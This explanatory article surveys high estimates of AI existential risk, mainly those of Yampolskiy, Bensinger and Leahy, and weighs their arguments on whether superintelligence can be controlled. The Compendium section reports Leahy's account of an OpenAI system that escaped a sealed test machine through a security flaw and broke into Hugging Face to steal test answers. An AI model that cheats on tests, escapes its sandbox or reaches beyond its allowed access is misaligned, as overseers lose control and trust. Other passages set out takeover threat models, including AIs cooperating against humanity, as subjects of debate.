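# High p(doom) beyond Yudkowsky: Yampolskiy, Leahy, Bensinger, Elmore and others

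## What a high p(doom) claims, and who states one

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The term began on the online forum LessWrong, where a programmer seems to have coined it in 2009. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly of the risk. Published estimates range from almost zero to more than 99.9%.

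Eliezer Yudkowsky and the organisation he founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly everything, would probably kill everyone. Others have reached similar conclusions, though not always for the same reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, holds that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, co-wrote *The Compendium*, an online document about the race to build superintelligence. Rob Bensinger has argued MIRI's case while working there. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the training of more capable general AI until developers meet stated conditions.

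### What the number leaves out

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 50% may still disagree widely, partly because they may have different outcomes in mind. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who invented one of the standard methods for training chatbots, gave two figures that could each be called his p(doom). He put a 20% chance on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same ten years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reproduce both figures in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book.

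The period these estimates cover varies as much. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, at the AI company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy for his probability, Yampolskiy answered "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman picked a hundred years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Many people name no period, which PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* acknowledges makes comparison difficult.

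Most of the confusion, though, comes from unstated conditions. Suppose someone sees a 95% chance of extinction if anybody builds superintelligence, and a 60% chance that somebody does. Leaving aside every other route to disaster, the overall estimate is

0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, or 57%.

Asked for a p(doom), this person could honestly reply "95%" (a conditional estimate) or "57%" (an unconditional one). Someone with the numbers swapped, who sees a 60% chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence and a 95% chance that somebody does, would also reach 57% overall but have a different outlook. The first person has little hope of surviving superintelligence but a fair hope that nobody builds it, so political work looks most useful. The second has almost no hope of prevention and more reason to work on making the technology safe.

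Yudkowsky and Soares dislike single p(doom) figures for a related reason. Someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe may state the same number as someone who thinks it can but won't. They fear that if listeners always assume the first view, the forecast could help bring about the catastrophe. They would prefer several probabilities, one for each way society might respond. Society's response matters a great deal in the estimate of Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI. His p(doom) is 40%, and PauseAI explains the other 60% as largely "we can pause".

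In 2024 Hinton put the risk at "more than 50 percent" based on his own reading of the arguments, but he usually gives 10–20% to allow for the opinions of colleagues who worry less.

### MIRI's argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. They argue that training for success also produces goals, in the sense that a chess program "wants" to win when it defends its pieces and sets traps. These need not be the goals that the trainers had in mind. Evolution, for example, selected humans for survival and reproduction, and humans ended up craving ice cream. In their view, a superintelligence with goals that nobody chose would have little use for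 people, and it would win a conflict with them because it could think thousands of times faster than a human, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human can anticipate. Their conclusion is conditional on some group building superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, disputes each step. AI companies can pause training to run tests and make corrections, which no engineer did with evolution. Intelligence is also not the same as power, and tighter security, automated monitoring and rival AI systems might all hinder a takeover. The public may well become alarmed before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with safety methods on an AI too weak to kill everyone is poor evidence about the first AI that could, much as tests on Earth are poor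 evidence of how a spacecraft will fare near Mars. Kraus replies that they never explain why the two kinds of AI should be so sharply divided. If capability jumps, repairs may come too late, but if it grows in small steps, developers can find and repair failures in each generation, and a conditional estimate of 95% looks hard to sustain.

Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares reject 99.999%, the figure Hinton had attributed to Yudkowsky, as "an insane degree of confidence".

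### Who has stated what

Yampolskiy's estimate is higher still, but the reported figure varies. Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* (2024) gives 99.9% for human extinction. Fridman introduced him as being at "99.99 and many more nines", and an interviewer for Info-Tech Research Group gave the figure as "over 99%" within a hundred years. Yampolskiy first answered Fridman's question without a percentage, comparing lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

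The p(doom) of 90% or more commonly attributed to Leahy is second-hand. Those who list it cite a Future of Life Institute interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Leahy himself called extinction the risk that worries him most and said that in a contest over resources between humans and a more intelligent species, "I expect the more intelligent one wins."

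Bensinger polled other safety researchers in 2021 for *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, but he has described his own view in words. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he wrote that things look "extremely dire, but not hopeless". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Elmore has no widely quoted p(doom), and the case for a pause does not depend on a particular figure.

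Several other public figures have also given high estimates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. In work published in 2023, he argued that the danger comes from competition, which pushes companies and armies to adopt the most effective AI systems, including systems that look after themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, put his estimate at 70% in 2023 and called estimates below about 20% "very unreasonable". He said his case required no exotic technology, only clearly possible things such as persuasion, hacking, engineering and warfare.

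Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates, explains his estimate in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He argues from Yudkowsky's worldview but gives only a 10% chance to "foom", slang for an AI improving itself to superintelligence very abruptly. If both of his numbers cover the same period, at least 40 of his 50 percentage points must come from slower scenarios.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had a p(doom) of about 70% in 2025, according to second-hand accounts. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, he argues that once the intelligence that shapes the world is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, and that one can reject many of the detailed assumptions "and still see this". One of the main cruxes between high and low estimates is whether catastrophe or survival requires several conditions to hold together. Mowshowitz and MIRI think survival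 does. Five independent conditions that are each 80% likely will all hold about 33% of the time, so p(doom) is about 33% if catastrophe requires all five and about 67% if survival does.

Two more estimates circulate mainly second-hand. In April 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put the chance that a race to AGI ends in humanity losing control at above 90%, based on his group's calculations of how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, is listed at 90–99% and has called doom his "mainline prediction", meaning what he expects to happen on the present course.

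| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome and period | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9%, often with more nines | June 2024 | Human extinction; a hundred years in the Fridman interview | Business Insider; Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Connor Leahy | 90% or more, second-hand | November 2024 | Not specified | Lists citing his Future of Life Institute interview |
| Rob Bensinger | No number: "extremely dire, but not hopeless" | April 2023 | Ruin from AGI; no period | MIRI |
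| Holly Elmore | No widely quoted number | – | – | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (for comparison) | 99.5% | By 2025 | Roose's death through AI; no period | Remark to Kevin Roose, in Kraus |
| Dan Hendrycks | Above 80% | 2023 | "Doom", undefined; no period | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | 2023 | "AI doom", undefined; no period | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Liron Shapira | 50% | 2026 | Human extinction within our lifetimes | Shapira |
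| Joep Meindertsma | 40% | Undated | Very bad outcomes, such as extinction; no period | PauseAI |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Fortune |

Someone can state a "high" p(doom) without expecting doom. Shapira's estimate is 50%, Meindertsma's is lower, and Hubinger's stated minimum is far below 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call all three alarming, since they think a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the field immediately.

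### How unusual these estimates are

An estimate of 90% is unusually high even among people who work on AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine answered 70% or above. One respondent put extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment, so the wording of the question matters here too. The guest list probably skews the results in both directions. People who think the risk is negligible seldom attend such summits, and critics complained that the invitations favoured one circle of opinion, distinct from those of MIRI and the pause movement.

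AI researchers generally give lower numbers. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Their median probability for extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. For the version limited to the next hundred years, the median was 5%, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

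Some researchers objected to the survey's design. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that several questions required respondents to assume that someone will build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which humanity would die out. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

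In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to another objection, that people worried about AI were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and the median among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought was 5%, the same as for everyone else. This resolves most of the concern about a biased sample, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

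In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 researchers and engineers about nine statements on AI, using Bensinger's definition of AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, without drives of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs", academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

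The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Field takes this as a sign that explaining such ideas better would narrow the gap in concern. It might, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature, and his sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship he belonged to.

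### September 2026

These estimates stayed a specialist matter until Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that this was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he left two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so.

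Lichtenberg (2026) remarked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that plenty of people had issued the same warning before. This time current employees confirmed it. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here", gave his figure of more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's IPO. The article explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

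The estimates lost their original time frames when they were repeated. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, or about 2030, and Hubinger about the next ten years, to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critical article (Shendruk, 2026), changed Hubinger's estimate to a chance of destruction "by 2030".

### Are the numbers only guesses?

The slip doesn't affect her main complaint, which is that no data support the 10%, yet a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. The economist Tim Harford similarly mocks the habit in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), asking "why not just make up a number" if there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Hinton agrees with the critics about his own figure. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports. Yudkowsky and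 Soares complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers like baseball cards.

Grace concedes that the forecasts in her survey are unreliable, but argues that nobody can avoid forecasting. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already betting on some view of its harms and benefits, and she would rather have the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he does not know how worried to be, but he shows why a rough figure can be enough. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population.

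This is a good defence of rough estimates. Ignoring the risk would be reckless whether it is 5% or 50%, and a decision-maker can know that without trusting either figure. But the defence doesn't justify distinguishing a 99.9% chance of extinction from a 99.99% chance. No survey or track record could separate the two, and Yampolskiy does not appeal to one. His near-certainty is only as well supported as his argument that control is impossible.

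## Whether superintelligence could ever be controlled: Roman Yampolskiy and Rob Bensinger

People who say a superintelligence can't be controlled may mean that control is provably impossible, or only that they can't see how anyone would do it. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2008 and said he had only ever meant the weaker claim. Yampolskiy argues for the stronger one. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes Yudkowsky's distinction and then tries to show that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. Bensinger thinks safe designs exist, but that humanity will probably build a dangerous superintelligence before it finds a safe design.

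The difference affects what a pause could achieve. Bensinger thinks researchers could solve the problem with more time, and writes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that he would be "outright optimistic" if AGI were 200 years away. If Yampolskiy is right, 200 years of research would not be enough, and the only safe course is never to build superintelligence.

### Yampolskiy's three claims

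Yampolskiy works at the University of Louisville. The title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, lists three claims he had already defended in papers. He argues that people cannot control a superintelligence because they can neither understand nor foresee what it does.

Yampolskiy calls certain AI decisions "unexplainable" because no explanation of them can be both completely accurate and simple enough for a human to follow. The only completely accurate explanation of a decision is the whole computation behind it, and anything shorter leaves something out. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) add in *Impossibility Results in AI* that many shorter explanations will fit the same decision, so a dishonest system could pick one that sounds harmless.

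"Unpredictable" means nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict all its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof is less damaging than it looks, because safety doesn't require predicting every action. A weak chess player can't predict a chess program's moves but can be sure it won't make an illegal one. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They also grade the results they survey, listing unexplainability as unproven, since it depends on treating an explanation as a formal proof, and marking the proofs of unpredictability and uncontrollability as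 not rigorous.

### The car and the order to disobey

Yampolskiy begins his argument that AI is uncontrollable by separating four things that "control" could mean. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
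| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Under explicit control, the human is in charge but unsafe, because the AI takes orders literally and people give foolish or malicious orders. Under delegated control, the AI may look after the human well, but the human no longer decides anything. Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that trade some safety for some control, or the reverse, and guarantee neither.

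Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control is a paradox in which someone orders an AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Either way, it cannot simply follow the order. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

The paradox proves very little about danger. A soldier could not carry out the order "Disobey!" either, yet armies control soldiers well enough for most purposes. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof covers only explicit control, under "degenerate conditions", and that it applies equally to humans and even to a person's control over themselves. They leave the other three kinds of control to further research.

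Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy argues against delegating control in this way because these improved humans would differ so much from living people that serving their values would amount to replacing us. Some readers might still accept a wise AI guardian as a good outcome, and his argument doesn't show that such an AI would kill anyone.

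### What the theorems rule out

The more serious mathematics comes from the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being safe. Yampolskiy reproduces a related proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm humans. Someone could then write a program that runs a second program and does harm only if the second one finishes. Checking the first program would show whether the second ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

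But developers need only one superintelligence that they have good reason to trust, not a checker that works on every program, and they can choose a design that is easier to check. Yampolskiy says that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable and controllable. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that our chances of controlling a superintelligence from outer space would be roughly zero, but that this is fortunately not the task, because people will design the machine themselves.

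Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but replies that, in practice, the first AGI will probably come from people who did not design it for safety. A leading machine learning conference might draw 10,000 people, of whom 100 attend its safety workshop, so he gives safety-minded researchers about a 1% chance of building AGI first. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%. That leaves about a 91% chance that the first AGI will be what he calls an "arbitrary" AI, one that might as well have come from outer space.

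This is a poor estimate. A few companies build the most capable systems, and conference attendance is weak evidence of what they do. An AI that its makers did not design for safety is still not a random program, since they choose its training and can test the result. The larger problem is that the reply is no longer an argument that control is impossible. If the trouble is that careless people will build superintelligence first, then control is possible and humanity is failing to achieve it, which is Bensinger's position.

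Yampolskiy also defends his position by appealing to the burden of proof. He found no proof that anyone can control a superintelligence, and he thinks those who want to build one should have to supply it. That is a reasonable demand to make of a company that wants to take the risk, but it doesn't support a particular probability of disaster, because a system can be safe even if nobody has proved that it is. People rely on plenty of software that nobody has proved correct. Yampolskiy would answer that ordinary software cannot kill everyone, and that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

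### From imperfect control to 99.9%

Yampolskiy argues that imperfect control becomes near-certain doom over time. He compares the problem to building a perpetual motion machine, because a safety system may work for a while but would have to keep working forever against a superintelligence that keeps learning and changing. *On Controllability of AI* repeats a rule from his earlier work that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."

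How long the wait would be matters a great deal for an estimate that covers a hundred years. The following arithmetic is only an illustration, not Yampolskiy's own model. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* in every year, independently of the years before, the chance over a century is

1 − (1 − *r*)^100.

For the total to reach 99.9%, the annual risk *r* must be about 6.7%. The total is about 63% if *r* is 1%, and just under 10% if *r* is 0.1%. All three cases fit the claim that perfect safety is impossible. Catastrophe is not certain even in the long run. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year as safety methods improve, the chance that catastrophe ever happens is only about 18%.

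Yampolskiy would expect the risk to rise instead. He argues that a general AI can fail in infinitely many ways, that every safety patch introduces new weaknesses, and that an attacker needs to find only one. He may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering, and none of the theorems gives a rate.

A figure of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a mistake in the argument. Suppose Yampolskiy is 95% sure of his reasoning and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it were wrong. Even if doom were certain when the reasoning is right, his overall estimate would be at most 97.5%. A 5% allowance for error seems modest, since his own survey marks the central proof as not rigorous.

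Losing control also doesn't have to mean extinction, the outcome usually attached to Yampolskiy's 99.9%. He himself says it "just means we are not in charge", and compares us to babies, whose parents are far more capable than they are and usually take good care of them. A permanent loss of control could still count as an existential catastrophe on the broader definition, but the 99.9% would then be the probability of a less lethal outcome.

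His recommendations are milder than his estimate. He suggests that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system might carry "only a limited degree of risk". He would like developers to look into collections of powerful but narrow AI systems instead of a single general one, and governments to consider moratoriums and partial bans. He also asks for more safety research, because it can make AI safer, though never completely safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that probabilistic guarantees are attainable but 100% guarantees are not. They then ask "how much is enough?", which cannot be determined from the theorems.

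### Bensinger's case: possible, but not in time

*On Controllability of AI* includes a list of reasons for pessimism that Bensinger sent to Yampolskiy. He writes, for example, that researchers have made slow progress or none on the relevant subproblems, and that the world handles even easier problems badly. All of his reasons concern how difficult control would be, and none implies that it is impossible.

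Bensinger developed this case in two essays in 2023, when he was on MIRI's staff. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives ten reasons. Among them are that nobody knows how to align such a system, that today's AI is opaque, and that secure software has nearly always lagged far behind insecure software. He also argues that developers can't safely train an AI not to kill people by showing it real examples of itself doing so, and must rely on imperfect substitutes. Bensinger thinks people could deal with each difficulty separately, but that together they put humanity in "a very dark situation". He also complained that neither AI researchers nor the wider world took the danger seriously as of April 2023, though he added that this could change. That complaint is harder to make about the wider world since the alarm of September 2026.

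His most distinctive claim is that ambitious plans are dangerous whoever or whatever makes them. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve an enormous technical feat, such as running a human brain as fast software. He argues that most such plans would involve gathering as many resources as possible and removing anyone who might interfere. Human plans seldom look like this because humans share values and ways of thinking. He expects AI systems built with current methods to produce plans closer to a randomly chosen one.

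A commenter on LessWrong objected that training does not sample at random from everything that works, because it favours simple solutions. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, and Bensinger had already admitted in a footnote that neither random plans nor human ones are a good model of current AI. But simple solutions can still be dangerous, so the criticism removes one reason to expect dangerous plans but doesn't show that plans will be safe.

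### The argument in five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a version of the case with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, supplied one, and noted that he had not waited for his colleagues at MIRI to endorse it. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental equipment to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. In simplified form, the premises are:

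1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they understand their situation, are able to do it and do not value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make them powerful enough to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs of both kinds are very unlikely to come in time, the first three premises make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
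5. Breakthroughs of both kinds are very unlikely to come in time.

By "early" Bensinger means within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, and he thinks that a few months is plausible.

The opening premise relies on instrumental convergence. People use resources and might build a rival AI, so an AI that did not care about them would have reasons to get rid of them, whatever its goals. One reader replied that an indifferent AI would still need human industry to keep it running, so killing everyone would not make sense until it could replace the whole economy. This is a good reason to expect a delay, but the AI would again have reasons to get rid of people once it could do without them.

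Bensinger distinguishes between understanding human values and caring about them. He argues that a capable AI will learn what humans want, whatever its own goals are, because this knowledge helps it predict the world. Evidence that an AI understands morality therefore does not show that it will act morally.

The last premise is less well supported than it looks. The argument depends on breakthroughs being very unlikely, but Bensinger says he only "weakly" predicts that there will be none. He replies that the premise is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough might come and still not be enough. That is true, but for the conclusion to follow, he would then have to add a premise that any breakthroughs will very probably fall short.

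Still, the premise about early capabilities is the most vulnerable, because the urgency of the others depends on it. Bensinger says that much of the difficulty comes from time pressure, and that decades of work with STEM-level AGI would give people far more room to learn from failures and pass laws. He also says that MIRI has never written a definitive case for expecting such systems to be very powerful. His evidence includes the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, which went from losing to professionals to beating everyone within about a year.

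Several readers objected to this premise for the same reason. A computer can play Go against itself millions of times, but new technology requires experiments, which take time and often fail, and thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a brilliant AI might need years to acquire the means to overpower humanity, and people might notice. Bensinger replies, in effect, that the bottleneck is thought. Biology already contains molecular machines that an AI could put to new uses if it understood them deeply enough, and an AI with an internet connection could pay people to do the laboratory work.

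Neither side can settle this by argument alone, because the answer depends on how much experimenting a much better scientist could avoid. If the objection is right, there would be more time for the breakthroughs that Bensinger thinks will come too late, but that would not make superintelligence safe.

He has a better answer to the hope, also raised by Kraus, that rival AI systems will keep each other in check. If none of them values human survival, none has a reason to protect people from the others, and they may even have a reason to cooperate against humanity.

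### How sure anyone can be

Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky throughout both essays and expresses no major disagreement with him. He is more guarded about the argument that survival needs many things to go right. He agrees that this makes it possible to justify a high p(doom) but does not think it proves that p(doom) is high. He notes that rocket launches also need many things to go right, and NASA usually succeeds.

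He also reproduces a conversation in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky how he could be so certain. Englander said that other informed people have different models of the problem, most of which imply a much lower risk, and that giving those models any weight should lower the estimate. Yudkowsky answered that every hard problem attracts optimists, however hopeless it is, so their existence isn't evidence about the risk. He argued that recruiting more people with theories of why a badly designed flying machine should fly won't make it fly.

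Englander was asking how likely it is that the pessimists have misunderstood the problem. That possibility should lower a very high estimate even if every optimist's theory is wrong in its details. Yudkowsky is right that optimism alone is not evidence, but Englander was not proposing to count optimists.

Bensinger's 2021 survey gives some idea of what other specialists thought. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* he contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been

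- because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, or
- because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI not doing as intended. The means were about 30% and 40%, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

The wording matters to the disagreement between Bensinger and Yampolskiy because "enough" research meant something like ten thousand of the best researchers working together for 200 years. Someone who thinks control is impossible should expect even that to fail, and so should give a low answer to the question about research and a high one to the question about AI not doing as intended. A few respondents answered this way, but most of those who explained the gap between their two answers gave other reasons, such as developers ignoring the research. Only one published comment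 mentions that alignment might be impossible, and it lists this as one of three possibilities. Overall, the answers suggest that these specialists thought a large enough effort would remove much of the risk.

The respondents may not be representative, however. More than 60% of those contacted did not reply, and people with strong views may have been more inclined to answer. Some had probably followed an online debate in which Bensinger argued that the risk was high, and he warned that his job at MIRI might have influenced them too. The results still fell short of his forecast that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved safety problems above 10%. Among the respondents who came closest to that description, 58% did.

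## What drives the race to superintelligence: Connor Leahy and The Compendium

While Yampolskiy and Bensinger write mostly about what a superintelligence would do, Connor Leahy writes more about the people trying to build one and why none of them stops. He became known through EleutherAI, a grassroots community that built some of the first open-source language models, and later founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. He was Conjecture's chief executive when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him in November 2024, and the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast episode *The Compendium* (March 2025) still lists him at Conjecture. According to ControlAI's profile *Connor Leahy*, he is now US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence.

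In 2023 Leahy was still promoting a technical plan called CoEm, short for "cognitive emulation", which he discussed on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Developers would build AI systems that have known limits and reason in steps people can follow. He has since turned to policy, and *The Compendium* (2024) relies on global governance for a solution.

### How the argument runs

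Leahy wrote *The Compendium* with Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, for readers with no technical background. They share MIRI's premise that companies grow AI systems instead of writing them. Leahy explains the danger by comparing AI with ordinary software, where each new feature makes the code harder to manage until nobody can safely add more. He retells a programmer's story about Oracle's database, which has about 20 million lines of code. In the story, an engineer who changes a few lines spends days running millions of tests and then fixes thousands of failures.

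Complexity therefore limits how powerful an ordinary program can become. This limit mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can make a model more capable by adding data and chips, without understanding its faults. Companies test their models, but Leahy says these tests only show whether the scores look good. Unlike software tests, they don't check each part separately.

His interviewer objected that OpenAI had sold a chatbot for years and nothing had gone fantastically wrong. Leahy disagreed, and by 2026 he had an example. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarises his account of an OpenAI system that got stuck on a test inside a sealed-off computer, escaped through a previously unknown security flaw, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. As Leahy tells it, the system was cheating rather than trying to seize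 power, but the case does support his claim that hidden faults matter more as capabilities grow.

In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues next argue that "humanity lacks a formal theory of intelligence". Nobody can calculate what the next system will be able to do, or where progress will end, so Leahy and his colleagues rely on the trend of AI passing human benchmarks. The lack of a theory also makes their forecast less certain, but the trend has continued since they wrote. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly invoked the arrival of AGI that September.

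The Compendium predicts that AGI will lead quickly to superintelligence, because an AI that can do everything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research and help build its successor. It compares humanity's prospects with those of the many species that humans have driven to extinction, mostly without malice. It argues that a much more capable AI would reshape the world for its own purposes, and people would be powerless to stop it.

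### Who is racing

Leahy says economics alone can't explain the race, because for years building AGI made little sense as an investment. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he divided the people driving the race into five overlapping groups.

| Group | Why they want AGI | Leahy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To create an ideal future, which they trust themselves to do | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI |
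| Big tech | Power | Microsoft, Google and Amazon |
| Accelerationists | They think new technology is always good | Libertarians (he named nobody) |
| Zealots | They want AI to replace humanity | Larry Page, a co-founder of Google; the AI scientist Richard Sutton |
| Opportunists | Money and influence | People who previously worked on blockchain |

According to Leahy, utopists started the race at small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and big tech now pays for most of it. He considers big tech more ruthless but easier to regulate, because its behaviour is predictable. He worries most about the utopists, because people who expect to create a paradise can justify almost anything that gets them there sooner.

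The groups are a useful reminder that a law which reduced profits might not deter everyone. They are weaker as evidence about particular people. For example, Leahy puts Page among the zealots because, by his account, Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for not wanting AI to wipe out humans, but this is a second-hand report of a private argument.

### Why nobody stops

If one company stopped, less careful competitors would carry on. Leahy adds that people who worry enough about extinction leave the AI companies or never join, so those who remain worry less. He would give no weight to an oil executive's doubts about climate change for the same reason. This selection explains some of the industry's optimism but not all of it, since several current employees of AI companies publicly supported a ban in September 2026. It also affects campaigners, because someone who thought the risk was small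 would be unlikely to run ControlAI.

Leahy doesn't accept competition as an excuse. He says an executive who truly felt trapped would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper, and ask for help stopping everyone at once. Some executives have since done part of this. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were at odds with President Trump, who was resisting calls for more oversight. But their companies were still racing, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month.

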